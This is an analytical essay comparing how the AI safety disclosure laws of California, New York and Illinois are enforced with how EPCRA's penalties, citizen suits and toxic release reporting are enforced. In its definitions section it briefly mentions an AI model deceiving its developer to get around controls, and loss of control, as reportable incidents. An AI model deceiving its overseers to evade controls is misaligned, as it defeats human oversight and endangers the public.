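# Enforcing AI disclosure duties: penalties, private suits and whistleblowers, compared with chemical right-to-know law

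## Ways to enforce a duty to disclose

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority. Legislatures impose such duties where a company knows much more about a danger than anyone outside it. US pollution law relies heavily on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026), many federal statutes make polluters identify themselves, obtain permits and monitor their own operations because pollution spreads, is hard to detect and is even harder to trace to one source. One such law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA), makes plants report their hazardous chemicals and lets any person sue a plant that fails to do so.

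Since 2025 three US states have applied the same approach to artificial intelligence. The leading developers had already begun to publish safety documents voluntarily, but unevenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that California's governor had asked for advice, recommended "trust but verify", which meant making companies publish more and building independent ways to verify what they publish. The laws that followed do a good deal to make companies publish more but, outside Illinois, less to provide independent verification.

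### What the state AI laws require

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share four duties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system card that developers already tend to publish with a new model can serve as this report. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Finally, it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

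California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, but its framework duty and audits begin on January 1, 2028. The three texts match almost word for word in places, and Davis Wright Tremaine's law-firm briefing, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats them together as a de facto national standard.

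Their definitions are narrow. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that develops such models and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers share some of the duties, but only the large ones face penalties for breaking them. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. A critical safety incident is one in which harm of that kind actually occurs. The term also covers a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers, set in training, that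 determine its behaviour). It also covers an episode outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Three kinds of breach

A company can break a disclosure duty by not filing, by filing late, or by filing something false or incomplete.

Missing and late documents are often easy to spot. If a developer releases a model without posting a report on its risks, anyone can see from the developer's website that the report is missing and, by checking again, when it appears. But the observer has to know that the law covers the developer, which depends on an amount of computation that outsiders may only be able to estimate. California's legislature recognized this difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it proposes new definitions, to consider whether parties other than the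 developer can verify who falls under them.

A false report can be punctual and complete in form, so showing that it is false requires comparing it with other evidence. Outsiders can check a few claims by testing the released model, such as a system card's claim that the model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen. They have no comparable way to learn whether the developer ran a promised test on an earlier version, what the result was, or how well the developer protects the model's weights. The evidence on those points is in test logs, internal messages and people's memories, all inside the company.

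Incomplete reports are worse in one respect, since they may contain no false statement to refute. The state laws call for summaries, which leave things out by design. They also let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator who later obtains access should still be able to find it. Proving that a statement was false would not be enough, because the ban does not apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator also needs evidence of what people in the company knew when they made the statement.

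Incident reports are an exception to this ranking, because a failure to file one is about as hard to detect as a lie in one. A model release is public, so anyone can tell when the deadline for disclosure starts to run. An incident inside a company may be known to nobody else, and the report goes to a state agency and is exempt from public records law. The public gets an annual summary with anonymised totals, the first of which is due in California on January 1, 2027. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a developer that has hidden an incident from one that has had none.

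### Who can act, and what each can know

*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of the subject, argues that the choice between state enforcement and private suits depends on who holds the information. When victims know who harmed them, private suits use that knowledge at little public expense, which may be why contract and accident law rest mainly on such suits. When victims do not know, or when the culprit is hard to find, the state may have to investigate, and the survey puts many violations of environmental and safety rules in this group. A false statement about AI safety is an extreme case, because its readers may never learn that it was false and there may be no victim to complain until something goes wrong.

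An agency that receives the reports can compare them across companies and over time, but what else it can learn depends on its powers. The US Environmental Protection Agency may visit a site, read documents, interview staff, take samples and send written demands for information that a court will enforce. It can also impose many penalties itself, and the Congressional Research Service counts more than ten new administrative actions by the agency for each new civil case in court. The state AI laws provide much weaker oversight. California's Office of Emergency Services, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency receive and review incident reports, but none of the three laws expressly allows them to inspect a developer's premises or records.

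Under all three laws, the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sues on the public's behalf for civil penalties, which violators pay to the state without a criminal conviction. Attorneys general can usually demand documents once they have opened an investigation, but they need a reason to open one, and a well-written false report does not give them one.

Private plaintiffs start with public information and their own experience. If their case survives early motions to dismiss, they can demand the defendant's internal documents, so they can use a lawsuit to find evidence as well as present it. Before that, they need permission to sue and standing. A private right of action is a clause in a statute that lets private people sue over violations of it. A citizen suit is a broader kind, in which any person may enforce a public duty without claiming damages. New York and Illinois expressly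 rule out private suits under their AI laws. California lets only the attorney general seek penalties, but its law doesn't expressly bar private suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Standing is the injury and interest that a plaintiff must show before a court will hear the case. In federal court, the injury must be concrete, traceable to the violation and within the court's power to remedy. A person who has only read a misleading system card may struggle to show such an injury.

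Employees cannot impose penalties, but they know the most, so in practice the other enforcers may depend on them to start a case. Someone who ran the tests, for example, can quickly tell that the published account of them is wrong. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Some pollution laws go further and pay whistleblowers. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a court may award a whistleblower up to half of the resulting penalty.

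Illinois will add a yearly audit by an independent body with a right to see internal records. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work.

### When a penalty deters

The basic economics of enforcement fits in one line. Let g be what a company gains from a breach, f the penalty, and p the probability that someone catches the company and a court imposes the penalty. The penalty deters when

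p × f > g

The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Gary Becker revived it in 1968. It assumes that a company cares only about average outcomes and is indifferent to risk.

A hypothetical developer promises in its safety framework to have outside testing done before every release, then decides to skip a round that costs $200,000. Suppose the penalty is $1 million, the maximum that all three states set for a first violation. If the developer publishes no risk report, the omission is obvious, and the chance of a penalty might be 80 percent. The expected penalty is then $800,000, four times what the developer saves by skipping the tests, so it does better to pay for them. If it instead publishes a report falsely stating that the outside testing was done, it is penalized only if an insider reveals the lie and the attorney general sues and wins. If the chance of that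 is 5 percent, the expected penalty falls to $50,000, which is less than the tests cost, so the developer does better financially by lying.

To deter the lie at that rate of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million. If the penalty stayed at $1 million, the chance of detection would have to rise above 20 percent. If the tests would also have delayed a launch by two weeks, at a cost of $3 million, the gain from lying would exceed the $1 million penalty even if the state caught every liar.

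Courts also make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence weakens both when courts clear the guilty and when they penalise the innocent. Suppose that the 5 percent is only the chance of ending up in court, that honest developers run the same risk, and that courts wrongly clear a quarter of the liars and wrongly penalise one honest developer in twenty. Lying then costs $37,500 on average and honesty costs $2,500, so the deterrent is the difference of $35,000.

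None of this shows that $1 million is too low. Under the same theory, the right penalty is the harm divided by the chance of detection. Disclosure penalties apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the relevant harm is the expected harm from the breach, which can be far smaller than the disaster the law aims to prevent. If a false report raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by one in 100,000, the expected harm is $10,000, and at a 5 percent chance of detection a $200,000 penalty would be enough. If it raises that chance by one in 1,000, the penalty would need to be $20 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

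The formula also omits several things that matter to real companies, of which reputation is probably the largest. A developer that the public catches lying may lose customers, staff and government contracts. In the example, a further loss of $3 million would bring the expected cost of the lie up to the gain, and a loss of that size is plausible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But reputation suffers only when the lie comes to light, so this loss also depends on p. Unlike a penalty, it may follow from an accusation alone, without a court finding, and an accusation can also hurt an honest developer.

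Developers and regulators also deal with each other repeatedly. A developer publishes a new report with every model, so one that lies has to keep its account consistent for years, and an authority that has caught it once will read its next report more suspiciously. New York and Illinois also raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for later violations.

Legal costs add to deterrence, because a developer under suit pays its lawyers whether it wins or loses. But the state has legal costs too, and an attorney general with a small staff and many other duties may decline a difficult case or settle it for a small sum. Polinsky and Shavell observe that settlements dilute deterrence, since an offender settles only if it expects to do worse at trial.

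A company responds to how likely it thinks punishment is, and it has little basis for judging that under a new law with no record of enforcement.

One way to obtain information without raising p is to reduce the penalty for offenders who report their own breaches. The survey's method is to set the penalty for a self-reported breach just below the expected penalty for staying silent, which means just under $50,000 in the example. The Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of this type. The state AI laws scale penalties to the severity of the violation but do not promise lower penalties for self-reporting. This matters most for incident reports, because a developer whose report would reveal that it had broken its own safety framework, itself a violation, has a reason to keep quiet if it thinks discovery is unlikely.

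The weak point in each of these calculations is the chance of detecting a false statement. The chemical right-to-know law has been tested on this point for four decades, and California's AI law for less than one year. Experience under both, and under the laws and lawsuits that fall between them, bears on whether anyone can check a company's statements about its own safety, and punish the false ones, when no inspector or auditor may look inside the company.

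## Penalties and citizen suits under the US chemical right-to-know law

Congress passed EPCRA in October 1986, less than two years after a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked the toxic gas methyl isocyanate and killed more than 2,000 people. Within eight months of the leak, another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, released toxic gas that harmed about 135 people. Senator Frank Lautenberg argued in the floor debate that hundreds of people at Bhopal could have escaped death or injury if they had known of the hazard and how to respond. Smith (1993), in *Thou Shalt Not Violate!*, a study of an early lawsuit under the Act, finds the same concern throughout the legislative record, where Congress sought to give towns the information early enough to plan with it.

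Each state has an emergency response commission, which appoints local planning committees of firefighters, officials, company representatives, journalists and residents. A plant that holds more than a threshold amount of an extremely hazardous substance must tell the state commission (section 302) and give the local committee the information it needs for its emergency plan (section 303). If a reportable amount of a listed chemical escapes, the plant must notify both bodies immediately and send a written follow-up (section 304). It must hand over the safety data sheets that workplace law already makes it keep (section 311). By March 1 each year it must send an inventory of its hazardous chemicals to the local committee, the state commission and the fire department (section 312). The inventory has a basic version, tier I, and a detailed one, tier II, which covers where and how the plant stores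 each chemical. By July 1 the plant must also report how much of each listed toxic chemical it released in the previous year (section 313). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the section 313 reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

Section 313 requires no measurement beyond what other laws already demand, so TRI figures are only as accurate as the records a plant already keeps. This also makes compliance cheap. For the section 312 inventory, EPA estimated in 1990 that fixed costs were $326 a year and variable costs were between $44 and $147, according to the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Citizens for a Better Environment v. Steel Co* (1996), the Act's best-known lawsuit.

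### Penalties under section 325

Section 325, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the penalties. The amounts below are the ones Congress wrote in 1986.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying an EPA order to comply with the emergency planning duties (sections 302 and 303) | $25,000 a day | Federal court |
| Failing to give the emergency notice or follow-up (section 304) | $25,000 per violation in a simple proceeding; $25,000 a day in a fuller one or in court, or $75,000 a day for a repeat | EPA or federal court |
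| Withholding the emergency notice knowingly and willfully | $25,000, two years in prison, or both; $50,000 and five years for a repeat | Criminal court |
| Breaking any requirement on inventory or toxic release forms (sections 312 and 313) | $25,000 per violation, each day counting separately | EPA or federal court |
| Failing to submit safety data sheets (section 311) | $10,000 per violation, each day counting separately | EPA or federal court |
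| Making a frivolous trade-secret claim | $25,000 per claim | EPA or federal court |

Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled the $25,000 figure. EPA's January 2022 guidance, *EPCRA Section 325*, lists a daily maximum of $59,107 for disobeying a planning order. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service put most maximum penalties across federal pollution law between $20,000 and $70,000 per violation.

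The daily count matters more than the size of any one penalty, as the lawsuit that Smith studied shows. In 1990 the Atlantic States Legal Foundation, an environmental group in Syracuse, sued Whiting Roll-Up Door Manufacturing, a door maker in Akron, New York, over missing reports from 1987 to 1989. The reports covered substances such as fuel oil, gasoline and paint. Counting by the day, the group alleged more than 1,000 violations over safety data sheets, more than 900 over inventory forms and more than 1,100 over the release form for toluene, a solvent. At the statutory maximums, the penalties would total at least $60 million. The count could have been higher, because an inventory form goes to three offices and the Seventh Circuit noted that failing to send it to each one is a separate violation.

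In practice, EPA asks for far less. Under its penalty policies, it starts from a base of $200 to $25,000, depending on the seriousness of the breach, the quantity of chemicals and the company's size, history, attitude and ability to pay. It then charges a lower rate for each day after the first. Because the penalty still grows with the delay, a company that is already late has a reason to file.

By the test p × f > g, failure to file an inventory form should be easy to deter. On EPA's estimate, a plant saved less than $500 a year by not filing, so one day's maximum penalty would outweigh the saving if the chance of paying it were above 2 percent. Yet many plants did not file. The Seventh Circuit cites a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, which found that many companies remained unaware of the Act long after it took effect. Roblan and Sage, in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*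 (1998), cite an estimate that as many as 40 percent of the plants required to submit a toxic release form did not do so. A penalty cannot deter a company that does not know about the duty, but the few large developers covered by the state AI laws could hardly claim to be unaware of theirs.

Section 325 sets lighter penalties for false reports than for missing emergency notices. A false TRI form can bring the ordinary civil penalty, which applies to a breach of any requirement of section 313. But section 325's only criminal penalty for a reporting failure is for withholding the emergency notice, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge someone over a false TRI form would have to use another law, such as the general federal ban on false statements to the government.

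A company can also escape penalties if its false report goes undetected for long enough. The government normally has five years to seek a penalty, and the Congressional Research Service reports that courts count from the date of the violation, not the date the government learns of it. If a violation recurs each day, the agency can still seek penalties for the most recent five years. Section 325 counts reporting violations by the day, which should help EPA penalize a plant that never corrects its form.

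### Who may sue, and over what

Section 326, set out in the U.S. Code's *Civil actions* (2018), lets "any person" sue a plant's owner or operator for failing to submit any of four filings: the written follow-up after a release, the safety data sheets, the tier I inventory or the toxic release form. Any person may also sue the government for neglecting its own duties under the law. The grounds listed in EPA's *EPCRA Section 326* include failing to set up the TRI database, failing to answer within 180 days a petition to add or remove a chemical, and failing to give the public a way to see the filings.

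A person who wants to sue a plant must first write to the plant, the state and EPA, then wait 60 days. The citizen may not sue if EPA has by then begun its own case over the breach and is pursuing it diligently. Action by a state does not bar a citizen suit, according to *An Environmentalist's Perspective on the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (Hanson, 1997). Hanson was a lawyer at the Land and Water Fund of the Rockies, which represented citizen groups. If EPA has done nothing, the citizen can file in the federal district where the breach occurred and seek an order to comply and the same civil penalties that EPA could have sought.

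Penalties from a citizen suit go to the US Treasury. EPA's *Civil action attorney and court fees, awarding of fines*, an official answer to a question from the public, confirms that the person who brought the suit receives none of the money. The court may order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. Small environmental groups depend on these awards because they do the work of finding plants that should have filed reports but did not.

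A separate provision lets state and local governments sue over a missing planning notice, missing safety data sheets or a missing tier I inventory, but it does not cover the toxic release form. The state commissions and local committees may sue for information they need for emergency plans and for the detailed tier II inventory.

Under these lists, ordinary citizens cannot enforce some duties, the most important of which is to give immediate notice of an emergency. Hanson describes a leak in Denver on March 29, 1995, when about 3,300 gallons of hydrochloric acid escaped from a rail tank car. A cloud of vapor drifted toward two neighborhoods, and police and firefighters went door to door to evacuate more than 200 people, many of whom spoke little English. The tank car's owner had failed to notify the authorities immediately. Section 326 allowed residents to sue over a missing written follow-up,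 but only the government could punish the failure to make the first call, which might have helped residents that day.

Filing a false form is also not one of the four failures. The section covers a failure to "complete and submit" a form, and a plaintiff might argue that a plant that made up its figures has not completed the form. But the suits that tested the section in the 1990s were about forms that companies had filed years late or not at all, which a plaintiff could prove from public files.

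### Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment

The Steel Company was a small manufacturer on the southeast side of Chicago. It cleaned steel with acid, a process called pickling. It had filed no inventory or toxic release forms since 1988, the first year they were due. An environmental group, Citizens for a Better Environment, discovered this and sent its notice letter on March 16, 1995. The company then filed all the overdue forms. EPA took no action, and the group sued on August 7.

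The company admitted that it had not filed on time, but argued that the breach was over and that EPCRA did not allow citizens to sue over past violations. The district court agreed and dismissed the case, relying on a ruling that same year by another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, on nearly identical facts. The Sixth Circuit had reasoned that section 326 mentions only completing and submitting a form, and that a company that files late has still done both. That ruling drew on the Supreme Court's 1987 *Gwaltney* decision, which barred citizen suits over wholly past violations of the Clean Water Act.

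The Seventh Circuit reversed the dismissal in July 1996, creating a conflict between the two appeals courts. It pointed out that the Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a company alleged "to be in violation", in the present tense, while EPCRA lets them sue "for failure to" file, which can be a past failure. It also relied on the word "under". Citizens may sue over a failure to submit a form "under" section 312 or 313, which the court took to mean in accordance with everything those sections require, including their deadlines. (The same reading would help a plaintiff who argued that a false form is not a complete one, though the court did not have to consider that.)

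The company argued that the 60-day notice would be pointless if a violator could not use the time to correct its violations. The court found that the notice still gives a plant time to show that the citizen is mistaken, stop daily violations from accumulating, or negotiate a settlement, and gives EPA time to decide whether to take over the case. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to allow suits over past violations, it kept a notice period.

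The court's most practical argument was that if a company could always end the matter by filing after the letter arrived, citizens could never recover the cost of finding the breach, and most would stop looking. Companies could also wait to file until someone complained.

The U.S. Department of Justice supported the group before the Supreme Court, arguing that citizens may sue a company that files only after receiving notice. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for Better Environment* (1998), the Court ruled against the group without settling what section 326 means. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that the group had no standing, which in federal court requires an injury that a judgment would redress. The majority assumed that lacking the information might be an injury, then considered whether each remedy the group had requested would redress it.

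A declaration that the company had broken the law was worthless, since the company did not deny it. The penalties would go to the Treasury, so they would not compensate the group. The group would receive its legal costs, but the majority held that nobody can acquire standing by suing for the cost of bringing the suit. The last remedy the group sought was an order letting it inspect the company's plant and records and receive copies of its compliance reports. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Env't* (1998), the majority accepted that such an order could remedy a continuing or imminent violation, but the group had not alleged one. A citizen suit that does allege one might therefore win outsiders access to a company's plant.

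All nine justices agreed that the case should end, but they disagreed about why. Justice John Paul Stevens read EPCRA itself as barring suits over past violations, citing the 60-day notice requirement and the rule that an EPA case blocks a citizen suit. Under that reading, Congress could have allowed such suits by amending the Act. The majority based its ruling on the Constitution, which leaves Congress much less room to allow them. Sheldon (1998), in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, criticizes the opinion as part of a longer effort by Scalia to limit Congress's power to grant standing by statute.

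Roblan and Sage object that the majority misunderstood the injury. They were hardly neutral, since both worked for the Atlantic States Legal Foundation, which had brought the Whiting suit and the one that the Sixth Circuit decided. But they have a point about the delay, because the people near the plant had gone seven years without information that emergency planners were supposed to have, and filing the old forms did not undo that. On their view, late filing leaves a community behind in its planning, and an inspection would have helped it catch up.

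They propose that Congress give successful plaintiffs a share of the penalty. This follows from the majority's reasoning that the penalties might count as redress if they were payable to the group. But some people would then look for technical breaches by companies that had done no harm, because a share of $25,000 per form per day would make suing profitable.

### Laidlaw and the escape by late filing

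Two years after the decision, *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) showed that a law review note entitled *Environmental Law-A Citizen Suit Under EPCRA is No Longer a Threat* had gone too far. The case was brought under the Clean Water Act against the operator of a South Carolina incinerator that had discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed, hundreds of times. As in the earlier case, the penalties went to the Treasury. The Supreme Court held that they could still redress the injury of people who used the river, because the violations were continuing when the suit began and penalties would discourage the company from continuing them. It also held that a company does not automatically end the case by stopping after it is sued. The company must show that the violation could not reasonably be expected to start again.

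After *Laidlaw*, *Steel Co.* still governs violations that end before the suit begins. A citizen can therefore get no penalty against a plant that files its overdue forms within 60 days of the notice letter, whether the forms are one month or seven years late. If the plant ignores the letter, the citizen can sue on day 61 and ask for penalties, and the plant cannot count on ending the case by submitting its forms after the suit begins.

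A rational company that knows this rule can wait for a citizen's notice, which may never come, and file the overdue forms only if it does. In the deterrence formula, the private penalty f is zero for any company that files within the notice period. The public penalty remains, since the government does not need to show an injury to sue. But Roblan and Sage report that EPA seldom acted after a citizen's notice, preferring to save its resources and let the citizen proceed. That was sensible while citizens could still pursue a penalty after the company filed, but after 1998 a plant that filed within the notice period could escape both the private and the public penalty.

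A company that habitually files late is a harder case, because its neighbors could argue that next year's breach is imminent. That would make their case more like *Laidlaw*. In a short concurring opinion in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for Better Environment*, O'Connor stressed that the group had alleged neither a continuing violation nor an imminent one. The majority gave little guidance on what would prove imminence, though it rejected the government's argument that a past violation is enough by itself.

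Late filing still has some value for the public. The group's letter led the Steel Company to file seven years of missing reports, and the group spent little more than the cost of the research. A resident who mainly wants to know what is in the tanks may be satisfied with that. A false report is harder to fix, because the company can't correct it without admitting that it was false.

It is also uncertain whether a missing report is enough of an injury to sue over in federal court. Hecker (1997), in *Citizen Standing to Sue for Past EPCRA Violations*, argued that people near a plant may suffer from both the lack of information and the pollution itself. Lower courts had mostly accepted such arguments. Plaintiffs told them that without the reports they could not decide sensibly where to live, and Roblan and Sage found only one EPCRA case that a court had dismissed for lack of injury. In *Federal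 Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court similarly held that voters could sue over campaign information that a statute entitled them to see. The Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit reports, where it looked for some adverse effect from not receiving the required information.

A person who lives beside a chemical plant can usually describe such an effect more easily than someone who reads a system card. These rules apply in federal courts, but California's courts apply their own.

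### How often anyone enforced the Act

Few EPCRA disputes produced a court decision. In 1996, almost ten years after the Act passed, the Seventh Circuit counted only about 20 decided federal cases. Many of the other disputes ended in settlement. According to Roblan and Sage, companies that received a notice typically filed their forms and then either negotiated or disputed the plaintiff's standing.

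A typical settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The company promised to comply fully, paid a civil penalty to the Treasury and covered the plaintiff's legal fees. Some decrees added a project to benefit the area. Whiting, the door manufacturer, agreed to buy emergency equipment for local agencies and to run a five-year program to prevent pollution and use fewer toxic chemicals. A court might not have been able to order as much after a trial. Hanson reports that most citizen plaintiffs followed EPA's settlement guidelines, which reduced the penalty well below the statutory maximum. EPA held that a penalty should at least take away what the company had saved by not complying. For an inventory form, that saving was a few hundred dollars a year, so the minimum penalty would be very small.

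EPA's larger settlements usually covered claims under several laws. In 1997, the paint company Sherwin-Williams agreed to pay $4.7 million in penalties and up to $10 million for a cleanup at its Chicago plant to settle claims under EPCRA and other environmental laws. It is hard to tell from the total how much the company paid for the reporting failures alone.

The record of citizen suits across federal environmental law suggests that most enforcement activity happens before a case reaches court. May (2003), in *Now More Than Ever*, found that each year since 1995 citizens had on average sent about 650 notices, filed at least 70 complaints and obtained at least 50 consent orders. That is roughly one complaint for every nine notices. Some of the companies that received notices but were not sued presumably complied or settled, and some citizens presumably gave up, but the totals do not show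 how many did which.

May also explains why a citizen might give up. A 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Buckhannon*, made it harder for plaintiffs to recover legal fees when the defendant complies before judgment. This affects statutes that reserve fees for a "prevailing or substantially prevailing party", as section 326 does. A company that fails to comply within the 60 days exposes itself to a suit under *Laidlaw*, but it may still be able to avoid paying the plaintiff's legal fees by complying before the court rules.

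Government enforcement was falling at the time of May's survey. EPA was referring 25 percent fewer water and air cases to the Department of Justice, and civil penalties had dropped by 62 percent. May took this as a reason to value citizen suits more. The decline is also a reason not to count on the agency to catch companies that citizens can no longer sue.

In 2026 federal enforcement still depended heavily on who was in office. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that enforcement policies at EPA and the Department of Justice often vary widely between administrations, and that the kind of project Whiting agreed to has become especially controversial. Congress can also raise or cut enforcement funding. It is also unclear how far EPA can keep imposing penalties itself, because the Supreme Court recently held that penalty hearings inside an agency may violate the right to a jury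 trial. If courts apply that ruling to EPCRA, EPA would have to take to court many cases that it now handles more quickly and cheaply on its own, and it might not pursue a missing form when the penalty would be only a few thousand dollars.

### Inspectors and employees

EPCRA gives an express right to inspect a plant only to the fire department. Under section 312(f), a plant that files an inventory must let the local fire department inspect the site on request and tell it where the chemicals are. A firefighter can see whether the drums match the inventory, but would learn little about how many pounds of solvent the plant released into the air last year.

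Sections 325 and 326 give EPA no comparable right. Section 325 lets it summon witnesses and demand documents in connection with a penalty hearing, but this is much less useful when EPA is still deciding whether to accuse a company. For site visits, EPA relies on other statutes. EPCRA became law in a package of amendments to the 1980 Superfund act, the main federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste. The Superfund act lets officials enter sites and demand records when they have reason to suspect a release, which makes it more useful for investigating an unreported spill than for checking a doubtful TRI form.

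But many of the plants that report to the TRI also need permits under the clean air, clean water or waste laws, which have their own inspection powers. An inspector checking a plant's wastewater can learn a good deal that bears on its toxic release form, and the form can be checked against records the company keeps for other regulators. No similar set of older laws gives inspectors a regular reason to visit an AI developer and examine its safety tests. A state that copied EPCRA's reporting duties and penalties for AI would therefore still lack this way of checking companies' reports.

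Sections 325 and 326 also neither protect nor reward a worker who reports a false form. The Superfund act and the main air, water and waste laws do forbid retaliation against workers who report breaches of those laws. To be protected from retaliation, an engineer who knew only that a TRI figure was invented would have to argue that one of those laws applied. The AI laws of California and Illinois, by contrast, contain their own bans on retaliation.

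## How accurate self-reported chemical releases proved to be

Plants have reported their toxic releases to the Toxics Release Inventory since 1988, and auditors and economists have checked those reports in several ways. The inventory therefore offers decades of evidence on how accurately companies report on themselves when inspectors rarely visit. When EPA recalculated plants' estimates, most were within a factor of two of the agency's figures. But in the early years many plants filed nothing, and none of the checks was good at catching a plant that consistently understated its releases.

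### How a plant arrives at its figure

A plant first works out whether it has to report. Under the original rules, manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees had to file a form for each listed chemical if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Most plants worked out these amounts by adding up the year's purchases from their records and adjusting for changes in stock, according to *Threshold Determinations*, a chapter of EPA's data quality report for 1994 and 1995.

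The plant must then report how much of the chemical it released. If it already measures its releases, because another law requires it or as part of routine operations, it uses those measurements unless it knows they are unrepresentative. Otherwise, EPA asks only for "reasonable estimates". *TRI Data Quality Activities* (Senthil, 2017) lists three accepted methods. A plant can multiply its output by a published emission factor, such as the average amount of solvent lost per ton of product. It can subtract the amount of the chemical that left in products and waste from the amount that came in (a material balance). Or it can make an engineering calculation, for example of how fast a liquid evaporates from a tank.

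A material balance can be very inaccurate when the release is a small share of the total. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of solvent, calculates that 97,000 pounds went into its products, and reports the remaining 3,000 as released. If the product figure is off by 2 percent, the true release could be as low as 1,060 pounds or as high as 4,940. EPA acknowledged the problem in a 1996 appendix, reproduced in MapCruzin's *Data Quality Program*. A plant that monitored its releases might get within 20 percent of the true amount. Without monitoring, estimates of leaks and of complex wastewater could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

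A figure can be ten times too low and still be lawful, as long as the plant estimated reasonably from the data it had. To penalize a false form, an enforcer has to show that the plant ignored better data or used an unreasonable method. The good-faith exception in the state AI laws creates a similar difficulty for enforcers.

### Plants that did not file

In June 1991, an official of GAO, Congress's audit office, told a Senate subcommittee that at least 10,000 of the 30,000 plants required to report had not done so (Peach 1991, *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*). Using data from 39 states, GAO estimated that at least 36 percent of these plants had filed nothing for 1988. Officials in some states put the share well above half. By March 1990, EPA's regional offices had identified only 403 of the plants that had not reported, issued complaints in 209 cases and resolved 68.

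Peach blamed poor screening and slow casework. GAO also asked Congress to give EPA the explicit inspection authority that the Act lacks. GAO's web page for *Toxic Chemicals* (1991) lists the request as closed and not implemented, because nobody had introduced a bill.

Plants that failed to report affected the national totals less than their number suggests. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, describe a 1996 study by Brehm and Hamilton of a Minnesota campaign to find such companies. The campaign found many, but they tended to be small polluters, and adding them hardly changed the totals, though their releases could still affect people living nearby.

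States could look for plants that had failed to file by comparing the inventory with records they already held, such as pollution permits, but this comparison could not show whether the other plants had filed accurate figures.

### Recalculating the figures on site

EPA sent auditors to 156 plants to recalculate their 1987 releases. Together, the plants had understated their releases by only 2 percent, largely because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. More than three-quarters of the individual estimates above zero were within a factor of two of the auditors' figure, but about 15 percent were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The data were therefore useful for studying national pollution, but not for residents who wanted to know about one plant. EPA visited another 90 plants to check their 1988 figures, and the totals roughly matched those calculated by its contractor.

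The auditors worked from the plants' own data and took no measurements, so they could find bad arithmetic or a poor choice of method but not a leak that nobody had recorded. If an auditor and a plant both relied on the same faulty emission factor, the auditor would also miss that error.

EPA's surveyors also checked whether plants had correctly identified which chemicals to report. Across the surveys for 1987, 1988, 1994 and 1995, plants made the right decision for more than 90 percent of the chemicals they used. This figure somewhat overstates how well they did, because it includes every chemical that a plant used in small amounts and rightly left out. The survey's figures for 1987 imply that plants missed about 8 percent of the chemicals they should have reported. For makers of inorganic chemicals in 1994, the share was about 16 percent.

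The errors mostly had mundane causes. One paint manufacturer reported its xylene but overlooked a data sheet showing that commercial-grade xylene was 15 percent ethylbenzene, which it should have reported too. Other plants filed forms they did not owe. One organic chemical maker kept reporting xylene after its use fell below the threshold because it feared that stopping would trigger an audit. The surveyed plants may have reported more accurately than average, though, because a plant with something to hide could decline the visit. EPA's site surveys were voluntary and confidential, according to its *TRI Data Quality Reports*.

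Desk checks cost less and cover every plant that files. EPA contacts plants whose releases have changed sharply, whose figures are identical for several years, or whose numbers conflict with what they reported to other EPA programs. It also contacts plants that keep large amounts of a volatile chemical on site but report little or no release to the air. These checks catch careless guesses, but a plant that understates its releases by the same proportion every year and in every filing would pass most of them.

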